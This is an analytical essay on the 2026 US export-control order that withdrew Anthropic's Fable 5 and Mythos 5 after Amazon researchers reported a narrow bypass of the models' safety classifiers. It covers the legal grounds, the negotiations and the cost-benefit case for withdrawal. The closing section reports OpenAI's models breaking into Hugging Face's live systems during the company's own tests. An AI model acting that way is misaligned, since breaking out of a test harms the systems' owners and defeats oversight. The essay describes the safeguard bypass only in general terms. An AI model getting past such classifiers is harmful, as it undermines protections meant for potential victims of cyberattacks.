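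The Pentagon dispute's influence on the June order is harder to judge. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled it a "supply chain risk", a label no US company had received before. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Officials' denials of a connection with the June order are weak evidence, since they would deny one whether or not it existed. The reporting also contains no direct evidence of retaliation. One official told Axios that some colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic another chance and now felt let down, which suggests that the company had little goodwill left when the bypass came up.

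In July the government gave a different explanation on the record. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and pointed to CAISI. He acknowledged that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said that no such review was required.

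If CAISI did supply the evaluation, its conclusion is puzzling, because by Anthropic's account CAISI's researchers thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards, both the original ones and the new ones. Both could be true if the evaluation measured what the model could do in the wrong hands rather than how easily someone could get past the safeguards. But in that case, the government could have reached the same conclusion before the release, without Amazon's help.

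Before Bloomberg published the letter, Tech Policy Press warned that almost everything on record was second-hand, much of it from people with something at stake. The published letter established the order's wording and official reason, but not who had said what to whom on 12 June.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials the next day. On Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter shows how much defenders valued the models, but it is weak evidence about the bypass because Moussouris, who signed it, wrote that the other signatories had not read the report.

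By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement, according to Herrera and Nolan. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can currently provide. The two sides had moved to a more achievable goal by Thursday 18 June, when Politico reported that they were working on a deal to restore both models and to develop a shared way of judging whether a future bypass was dangerous.

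Pressure also came from outside the talks. On 18 June members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department about what they understood to be a "significant new application" of export controls, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). On 23 June a customer, Legion, sued the government. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers, and it employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. It told the court that losing Fable 5 had caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

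On Friday 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards, probably because officials could approve its users one organisation at a time, which they could not do for Fable 5.

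Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" and to adjust the licence rules if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). His letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to customers worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners, including those abroad. Lutnick said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*.

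### The terms of restoration

The main technical change was the retrained safety classifier, which Anthropic developed in consultation with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases the model may still give some information, but the company considers it too little to help an attacker. The change also caused more false alarms on routine coding, which Anthropic promised to reduce.

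Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic's comparison, can find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the same demonstration. If the comparison is right, the new classifier mostly changes which model gives the answer. It would improve security substantially only if the technique could have drawn out abilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks, and Anthropic says the technique did not do this. The company had other reasons to agree to the change, however. It had just filed to go public, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its best products.

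The classifier also doesn't address the reason Lutnick gave in his letter. A foreign intelligence officer could still use Fable 5 for anything its safeguards allow, and Anthropic announced no nationality check when it reopened the model to users worldwide. Axios reported that it was still unclear what the company had changed to meet the department's concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals. Either officials had decided that the repaired Fable 5 was safe enough for foreigners to use, or they had used the concern about military intelligence mainly as a legal route to a shutdown they wanted for other reasons.

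Anthropic also published four commitments to the government:

- **Early access.** When a model materially advances abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with them.
- **Information sharing.** It will investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, notify officials and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response. Officials will also see its reports on attackers before publication.
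- **Joint research.** It will set up teams to work on priorities it shares with the government and provide computing power for official tests.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic describes the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and it had already let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The promise to notify officials of significant bypasses is the most relevant to what went wrong in June, when the Treasury Secretary heard about one from Amazon's chief executive. But Anthropic would still decide which bypasses count as significant, and it classed Amazon's as minor, so it might not have reported the finding under that promise alone. The company has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for grading bypasses.

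The published commitments do not specify a minimum period of early access, an amount of computing power or a penalty for breaking them. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote only that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. A fuller private agreement may exist.

The government gave up very little in return. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau can restrict a model's release if its developer ignores the process in the executive order. An unnamed official had told Axios in June that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration before release.

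## The export-control powers behind the order

Export controls normally restrict what leaves a country, such as a machine tool or a file of chip designs. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used them to restrict who could send questions to Anthropic's models. The law gave the department wide freedom to judge that foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was too risky. But that freedom covers only exports, and lawyers disagree about whether answering a question counts as an export.

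### A rule for one company

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most of these rules are public and apply to every exporter. BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for certain transactions by sending it a private "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation, and doesn't bind the company's competitors.

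BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Broader public restrictions often follow. The letter to Anthropic was much broader, covering every foreign national in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

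The government can impose a licence requirement this way more easily than a company can obtain the licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that BIS doesn't need their approval to send an "is informed" letter, S&P Global reported. Under the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited, officials also start by presuming that they will refuse an application. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence, but these conditions made his order close to a ban.

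### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act and a BIS regulation, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

| | 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) | Section 744.22(b) of the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| **What it covers** | Emerging and foundational technologies that the government has formally identified | Any item subject to the EAR |
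| **What officials must find** | That the technology is essential to national security | An "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use in certain countries |
| **What must happen first** | A review by several agencies, with a period for public comment | Notice to the company |

The first provision allows the method Lutnick used, because the U.S. Code lists "informing a person that a license is required for export" as an example of an interim control. However, the power covers only technology that has been through the identification process, in which officials must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology and whether controls would limit its spread. Anthropic's claim that a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws would have been directly relevant.

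Published accounts of the letter don't mention any such review of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Commerce could argue that the government had already identified some wider class of AI technology, but it would have to cite the decision that did so. Kessler's statement that no interagency review was necessary is therefore easier to defend under the second provision than under the first.

Section 744.22 sets two standards for requiring a licence. Under paragraph (a), any exporter needs one if it has "knowledge" that an item is intended for military intelligence in China, Russia or another listed country. Paragraph (b) lets BIS require a licence when there is only an "unacceptable risk" of such use or diversion. The section as published by BIS, with amendments up to September 2022, defines military-intelligence users as the intelligence organisations of armed forces, such as Russia's GRU, but doesn't define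 "unacceptable".

### How little the government had to prove

BIS could make its risk finding without establishing that an attack had occurred, that a bypass existed, whether universal or narrow, or that either model had crossed a cyber capability threshold. If Mythos 5 can find zero-days and the GRU wants them, there is some risk even before anyone reports a weakness in the safeguards. Mayer Brown, which doubts other parts of the order, accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the risk finding a factual basis.

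Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass was narrow and that weaker models could produce the same results. This is a good reason to consider the risk acceptable, but paragraph (b) doesn't require BIS to measure uplift against a baseline or consider the harm to defenders who lose the model, so a bad decision could still satisfy the regulation.

The finding must concern military intelligence. Lutnick cited that risk, but *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a News Times article carrying Bloomberg's account, reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions. He may have repeated the regulation's wording without facts to support it.

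The order's scope is harder to justify. A risk from Chinese and Russian military intelligence doesn't obviously explain why a Canadian programmer should need a licence. Commerce could answer that spies hide their nationality and open accounts through friendly countries, and paragraph (b) does cover military-intelligence users "wherever located". That is a fair reason to look beyond China and Russia, but a weaker one for shutting out Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company knows.

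### Deemed exports

Under section 734.13(b) of the EAR, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a Texas company that shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa has exported them to India, even if the designs never leave the United States. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons.

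The rule could have applied to Anthropic's customers as well as its own foreign staff. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might make a deemed export if its software automatically passed a foreign employee's request to a controlled model, even if the employee never logged in to the model directly.

### Does an answer export the model?

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the journal's blog, argues that Commerce probably lacked the power to stop foreign nationals in the United States from using the models. The argument has five steps:

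1. Inside the country, Commerce needs the deemed-export rule, which covers only a "release" of technology or source code.
2. A release has to reveal the technology itself. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not one.
3. BIS has treated cloud computing, in which customers use somebody else's computers over the internet, as a service outside the EAR.
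4. Fable 5's users are in much the same position. They send text and receive text, and never see the model's weights, design or source code.
5. Using the model is therefore not a release, so it cannot be a deemed export.

The essay anticipates an objection based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, giving access to the model may count as releasing it. The essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The comparison helps but doesn't settle the question, because the drafters wrote an exception for object code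 and none for access to AI models.

For users abroad, Commerce doesn't need the deemed-export rule, but it still has to show that Anthropic sends something controlled out of the country. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 make this difficult. BIS reasoned that a provider of computing power is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on the opinions and that they remain on the bureau's website.

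Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The House passed it in January 2026. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, although Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

The essay also raises a less convincing defence, that the EAR exclude widely disseminated software. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, but Anthropic never released the software itself. The company would struggle to argue both that its users never receive the model and that it has already distributed the model to the public.

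### The government's best argument

A cloud provider rents out a machine to run a program the customer supplies, whereas Anthropic's model writes the answer itself. If Fable 5 wrote a working exploit for someone in Moscow, useful information would have left the United States, regardless of where the model's weights were stored.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) develops the argument that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. The EAR treat "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items as technology, and those items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. The argument doesn't depend on whether the user receives the model, because the user plainly receives the answer. Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the letter became public, found the legal framework "facially plausible".

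Most answers from Fable 5 would not help anyone attack a computer, so Commerce still has to justify blocking all of them. Rozenshtein thinks the justification depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards work. If they reliably hold back dangerous answers, there is little reason to stop foreigners from getting the rest. If they don't, a complete block may be the only way to keep the dangerous answers in the country. On this theory the Amazon bypass matters a lot, although BIS didn't need it to find an unacceptable risk. But a bypass that produced only what Anthropic's cheapest model could produce would be weak evidence for a worldwide block.

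Another difficulty is that Lutnick's letter restricted the two models by name rather than certain kinds of answer, and didn't identify the controlled items that the models' answers would help someone to develop or use. The Harvard essay adds that answers a model has not yet written are at most "potential access".

The government's strongest argument concerns the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the actual technology. Giving them to a foreign employee is probably a release. But a control on weights wouldn't affect ordinary customers, who never receive them, and it might shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. The arguments support controlling weights and perhaps some dangerous answers, but they don't easily justify a ban on every foreign user.

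### Licensing by letter

The disclaimer of mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409 covers only the section that set up the voluntary review, so Lutnick's letter didn't violate it. But a developer might reasonably regard the review as compulsory in practice if staying out could lead to an export order. Kessler's warning to Congress in July encouraged that view. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model.

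One developer accepted limits without a public order. On 26 June, according to the law firm Mayer Brown, it announced that it would first release its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Mayer Brown doesn't name the developer, but the timing fits OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The company may have agreed for its own reasons, but the government had just acted against a rival.

Anthropic did not object to government control in principle. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models after third parties assessed them, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The letter was private and had no published criteria, so it offered none of those protections.

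Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House pressed Lutnick for criteria in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They put twelve questions to him on 18 June and requested answers by 26 June. Several went directly to the weak points in his case:

- Did Commerce complete the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies? (They cited the wrong paragraph, but the requirement does exist.)
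- What facts and technical tests supported the finding of an unacceptable military-intelligence risk?
- Do other public models, including open-weight ones, have the same ability, and did Commerce test them against the same standard?
- What would Anthropic have to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide?

Kessler partly answered the first two questions in his testimony. At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters. Kessler expected more rules on releasing frontier models but said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

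On the day of the House members' deadline, Lutnick partly reversed the order by exempting Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in "Annex A" to his new letter. The exemption, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), explicitly included "deemed exports", so Commerce was still treating access as something that could be an export.

The exemption depended on a user's employer, not nationality. A Chinese citizen at a listed company could use Mythos 5, while a British citizen at an unlisted one could not. This is an odd way to address a risk that Lutnick had defined by country, though it makes some sense if the listed companies screen their staff carefully. He published no criteria for getting onto the list.

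### An unresolved lawsuit and a new rule

Legion, a legal software company, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

The Harvard essay notes that the EAR have no such protection. But the emerging-technology section that Lutnick cited bars controls on technology covered by the same exemption. If Legion is right about Fable 5, Lutnick could lose the first of his two legal grounds and still have the second, the military-intelligence rule. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which may have left the court with little to decide. No ruling on whether the order was lawful has been reported.

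In November 2026 BIS extended its controls on remote access, but only for computing hardware. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a significant departure from the bureau's earlier cloud guidance. It also questions whether BIS has authority for the whole rule, since the Remote Access Security Act has not become law.

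The November rule doesn't settle the dispute over Fable 5, because it restricts how owners may use chips that have been physically exported. When Anthropic answers a foreign user from a server in the United States, no chip has been exported. The rule does give BIS another power to send "is informed" letters, again when the agency finds an "unacceptable risk", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

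Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS also used the rule to remove a Biden-era control on model weights, which it had never enforced. This was the bureau's public control on the part of a model that fits export law best. Mayer Brown had suggested in June that BIS could instead use an existing temporary category in its regulations to publish a control with technical criteria for the models it was worried about. Developers would then know in advance which abilities might require a licence, and the same rule would apply to Anthropic's competitors.

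## Whether one narrow bypass justifies withdrawing a model

Export-control law let the Commerce Department act against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without weighing the danger against the order's drawbacks, but judging whether the order was wise requires that comparison.

Trump's adviser David Sacks publicly defended the order the day after it took effect. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his view that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is almost certainly serious. He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Sacks wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic repaired the safeguards, so he was defending a temporary withdrawal, which is easier to justify than a permanent one.

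Many security professionals disagreed. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, led the group behind the open letter of 14 June, which had more than 100 supporters according to SC Media. The group wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". The group did not oppose all regulation. AI Village, a community of AI security researchers that helped draft the letter, accepts in its statement *On Fable and Export Controls* that states have a right to regulate their companies.

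### What one way in is worth

A defender has to close every gap because an attacker needs only one, and officials seem to have reasoned along these lines. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they concluded that if American researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. That inference is fair, because nobody can keep an easy technique secret for long. Amazon's researchers had a result within two days of the release, and Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read their report, found the technique easy, as Fortune (2026) reports.

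But the saying about one gap comes from network security, where an intruder who takes over one weak machine can use it to reach the others. A bypass doesn't usually give an attacker that kind of access, because the classifiers still check each new request. Someone who has persuaded Fable 5 to do one borderline task is not much closer to getting its help with ransomware, so how serious a bypass is depends on what it lets an attacker do.

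Stamos told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that the White House seemed alarmed by the model's ability to write a "proof of concept", which demonstrates that a flaw is real and can help both attackers and defenders. He said that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. Nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and ask for all its security bugs, he said, and Amazon didn't claim otherwise.

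This is a useful description of what Fable 5 normally allows, but weaker evidence about the bypass. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so the difference Stamos described comes from the safeguards. He probably couldn't tell how far Amazon's technique got past them, because he had apparently not read Amazon's report.

Moussouris goes further and denies that there was a bypass. Her denial is hard to accept as a matter of definition, because she says Fable 5 refused the researchers' first request and they then got useful security work out of it another way. Anthropic also calls this a bypass. Her more important claim, that the work was ordinary defence, could still be right, because a safeguard can fail without letting anything dangerous through.

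### Whether one bypass means there are more

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi explains the government's case with an analogy. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the keepers should worry about the escape, not the flowers. Similarly, it may not matter that Amazon's researchers found only minor flaws if their technique could have found serious ones. He accepts this reasoning for many accidents in AI safety but rejects the government's case because he thinks that this time the bear never left its cage.

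A single bypass is more worrying if it took little effort to find. Suppose again that searchers find bypasses of some kind at a constant average rate. If they find exactly one in *t* hours, the 95% confidence interval for the hourly rate runs from about 0.025/*t* to 5.57/*t*.

- After one find in 10 hours, the true rate could be anything from one every 395 hours to one every 1.8 hours.
- After one find in 1,000 hours, it could be anything from one every 39,500 hours to one every 180 hours.

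Amazon has not said how long its researchers searched. Their quick result suggests a short search and therefore a high rate, but *t* should also include the time spent by everyone else who was looking, and many people attacked Fable 5's safeguards that week. If a thousand teams each search for an hour and one finds a bypass, the total is a thousand hours, and counting only the successful team's hour makes the bypass seem much easier to find than it was.

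The calculation also covers only bypasses of the same kind. Anthropic had expected people to find minor ones, so finding one was weak evidence that there was a serious one as well. Suppose officials had thought there was a 10% chance that the safeguards had a serious weakness. If they did, somebody would report a minor bypass in the first week 99% of the time. If they didn't, somebody would still report one 90% of the time. After the report, the chance of a serious weakness is

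(0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.109

With these invented numbers, the probability rises from 10% to just under 11%. An official who had believed that the safeguards were nearly perfect should have changed his mind much more. The UK AI Security Institute's early progress towards a universal bypass gave officials better evidence of a serious weakness.

### One model behind two products

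The public product differs from the restricted one only in its safeguards, and Sacks's argument depends on this. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, makes the point more carefully. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people can easily bypass them, Fable 5 could pose a risk large enough that a government would step in if it came from any other technology.

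Anthropic can't reject the premise about the model without safeguards, because it made that judgment itself. The dispute is over whether the safeguards are easy to bypass. One technique that works for one kind of task doesn't show that they are, because a user who gets one task past the classifiers still faces the classifiers, the trained refusals and the monitoring on the next task.

However, the extra layers may have added very little protection against Amazon's technique. Moussouris explains that the technique worked because the requests really were defensive. A request that looks like ordinary maintenance to a classifier will probably look the same to the model and to an employee reading the logs.

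Officials and Anthropic also compared different things. Anthropic compared what Fable 5 had produced with what weaker models could produce, and found no difference. An administration official compared the models themselves, telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. This explains why Anthropic's main defence had so little effect. If the technique could unlock abilities that only Mythos has, it doesn't matter that GPT-5.5 could find the same minor flaws. If it couldn't, the strength of the underlying model is no reason to treat this bypass as an emergency.

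thezvi proposes an experiment that could settle much of this. Testers would take real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos had exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would then try to exploit it using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, while others tried with the two weaker models. If Fable 5 did better, the bypass gave real uplift.

Hiding the location of the flaw is important because a weak model can often spot a mistake in a short piece of code that somebody has already picked out, but may never find the same mistake in a large program. As with any capability test, a failure would not prove that nobody could get a better result. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published anything like this experiment.

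The same official gave Axios a different reason for caution. He said any model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration so that the government could first make sure its own national security systems were well enough protected. This is a sensible argument for delaying release, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone has found a bypass.

### What a withdrawal can and can't stop

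One reason to withdraw a model first and investigate afterwards is that withdrawal is quick to carry out and to reverse. Anthropic took both models offline within about five hours of receiving the order and could have restored them as quickly. But if an attacker has already learned of a zero-day from a model, withdrawing it later doesn't take that knowledge away. Tom's Hardware reports a fear of similarly irreversible harm, that a China-linked group suspected of having gained access to Mythos could copy its abilities into a model of its own.

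If the damage is permanent and the withdrawal is temporary, it makes sense to accept a fairly high risk of a false alarm. However, withdrawing the model only stops users from taking more. It doesn't recover what they took in the first three days. And if another model gives them the same help, the withdrawal delays them only by the afternoon it takes to switch.

Defenders also lose time they can't recover when a model is withdrawn. If a hospital would have found and patched a flaw in June but has to wait until July, criminals have those extra weeks to break in. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that restricting access creates "a massive imbalance" because policy binds defenders and not attackers. Stamos made a similar argument to Axios about China, which he said was stockpiling vulnerabilities while American companies raced to fix theirs.

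In August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months and that time to prepare was limited. If so, going eighteen days without the best tools in June 2026 did defenders more harm than it would have in a quieter year. But attackers can also find the many old flaws that defenders urgently need to repair, so leaving a serious bypass open would do more harm too.

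The earlier export controls that Moussouris worked to amend had a similar effect. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and dual-use exports, added controls on "intrusion software". She writes in Luta Security's post on the order that the wording was so broad it also covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

The June order also cut off people who could have helped judge the bypass. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, reportedly asked for an exemption for British people and companies, and the administration refused. According to thezvi, an official told the New York Post that exempting even a close ally would be "completely illogical". He also mentions a concern that the order shut out the UK AI Security Institute, whose experts were well placed after earlier testing to work out whether Amazon's technique led to a universal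 bypass.

Customers who leave because a model was withdrawn may not come back when it is restored. Stamos told The Verge, in remarks that thezvi quotes, that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States because they could no longer rely on American models staying available.

### Putting the two sides together

The arguments so far fit into one comparison. Take the period until the developer can repair the safeguards. Let *H*₁ be the expected harm from attacks if the model stays available, and *H*₀ the expected harm if it doesn't and attackers use the next best tool. Let *W* be the cost of withdrawal, including lost work, lost trust and the attacks that defenders could have prevented with the model. A government should withdraw the model when

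*H*₁ − *H*₀ > *W*

The left side is the harm added beyond the baseline. Many statements about the bypass concerned only *H*₁, such as Sacks's point that a cyberweapon is serious, while many replies concerned only *W*.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A repair will take two weeks, during which attackers will make 1,000 serious attempts to break into companies. Each success does $2 million of damage, and an attacker who uses the bypass succeeds 5% of the time. Withdrawing the model costs its users $40 million. The two columns differ only in how good the attackers' next best tool is.

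| | Weak alternatives | Strong alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the bypass | 5% | 5% |
| Success rate with the next best tool | 1% | 4% |
| Harm if the model stays available (*H*₁) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Harm if the government withdraws it (*H*₀) | $20 million | $80 million |
| Harm added beyond the baseline | $80 million | $20 million |
| Cost of withdrawal (*W*) | $40 million | $40 million |
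| Decision | Withdraw | Leave it available |

The answer changes when the next best tool succeeds 3% of the time. So two people who agree about the bypass, the damage and the loss to users can reach opposite conclusions because one rates the free tools slightly higher. This is why so much of the argument in June was about Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

The example simplifies by keeping *W* fixed. If attackers can switch to a nearly equal tool, so can defenders, and the withdrawal harms them less too. Critics of the order sometimes argued both that other models were just as good and that losing Fable 5 would cripple defence. Those claims are hard to reconcile for the specific tasks in Amazon's report, but they are more compatible for the whole product, because the order also took away everything else that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did well. Most of Fable 5's customers were not doing security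 work, and a free model that can find bugs does not reduce their losses.

A small chance of something much worse can outweigh all of this. In the column with strong alternatives, suppose there is also a chance *p* that attackers will extend the bypass to most of the model's abilities before the repair, which would add $2 billion of harm instead of $20 million. Withdrawal is then worthwhile when

2,000*p* + 20(1 − *p*) > 40

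in millions of dollars, or when *p* is above about 1%. An official who couldn't rule out a 1% chance of disaster had a respectable reason to act, even if he accepted everything Anthropic said about the flaws in the report.

But that official should have had the same worry on 9 June, when Fable 5 went on sale. If the chance that somebody would find a serious bypass was already above 1%, the same calculation justified stopping the release. Amazon's report was a reason to change course only if it made a serious bypass noticeably more likely. It is doubtful that a minor bypass of a kind the developer had predicted did so. The government's case is therefore stronger as an objection to selling a model this capable at all than as a response to one finding.

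Withdrawal also has to be better than the milder options, which the inequality leaves out. Fable 5 already sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic could have sent all programming requests there for two weeks, which would have annoyed many customers but kept the model available for everything else. The government could also have restricted Fable 5 and left Mythos 5 with its vetted partners, as thezvi argues. Each option needs its own estimate of the harm it would prevent and its drawbacks.

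He also thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked, and argued with them afterwards. His reason is political, since he considers the request itself nonsense. A voluntary pause of a few days would also have made sense technically, because it would have done much less damage than the order, left Mythos 5 running, and given everyone time for the experiment he proposes.

Repairs can also make a model less useful. Moussouris predicted that any attempt to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report would make the model worse at defence. She appears to have been partly right, since the new classifier produced more false alarms. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from a newsletter associated with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, reports that within days of the model's return, users complained about tighter limits on coding.

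### A rule for every developer

Anthropic's broadest objection was that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow bypass, new releases would essentially stop. This assumes that nearly every new model will have such a bypass, which is well supported. *The Shift*, from the security company Recorded Future, compares bypasses to vulnerabilities in ordinary software and describes a permanent solution as very unlikely.

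The conclusion is too strong, though, because a government could apply the rule only to models above a cyber capability threshold. In June 2026 that might have affected very few products. The rule would still have been odd, because if one minor bypass is enough to withdraw a model above the threshold, and somebody finds one for every such model, the rule amounts to a ban on selling these models to the public that takes effect a few days after release. A government that wants such a ban should announce it before the developer has customers.

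Officials could also have avoided some suspicion by testing other companies' products in the same way. The signatories of the open letter pointed out that the order left out Daybreak, OpenAI's rival product for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting frontier models may sometimes be warranted. But he wanted a transparent process with consistent standards, and said the administration had made no secret of its hostility to Anthropic. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, reports that the House members who wrote to Lutnick also asked whether rival companies should expect similar treatment.

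None of this proves that officials acted out of hostility. A government has to start with some model, and officials considered Anthropic's the most capable on the market. But neither the public nor other developers could tell whether this was a fair decision about the strongest model or an unfair one about an unpopular company.

Lawyers and policy analysts also disagreed about whether export controls were the right tool. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case for the government. Export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, she writes, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. R Street, the free-market think tank, replied that such controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials enforce them by tracking goods.

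R Street's objection is less convincing for Fable 5 than it sounds, because the model ran on servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and one letter from the Commerce Department was enough to shut it down everywhere. The objection is much stronger as a point about the baseline, because the department could not have shut down a Chinese model such as Kimi K2.7 with a letter. The easier it is to withdraw the best American model, the more likely attackers are to use one the department cannot shut down.

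### The Hugging Face break-in

A month after the order, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while taking part in the company's own tests. No customer had bypassed any safeguards.

The break-in makes the government's fears about capability more credible. It showed that models of this generation could get into the live systems of a technology company, so sceptics could no longer reasonably argue, as they could before July, that models did well only in simulations without defenders. In the inequality, this raises the expected harm from a bypass that releases most of a model's ability.

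Restricting customers would not have prevented the most serious known incident of that summer, which came from a test inside the developer's own laboratory. Classifiers on a public product don't protect against such a test. Even an order like the one against Anthropic would probably have made little difference, because it restricted foreign nationals and would have left American staff free to run the same test. Better isolation of the test environment and closer monitoring of the agents would have been more useful.

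Hugging Face is only one case, and it involved a different company's models, so it doesn't show that customers' bypasses are harmless. Public products may have caused no comparable disaster because their safeguards mostly worked. Incidents caused by customers are also less likely to come to light. OpenAI had records of what its agents did, while a criminal who gets a working exploit from a chatbot has good reason to hide where it came from.

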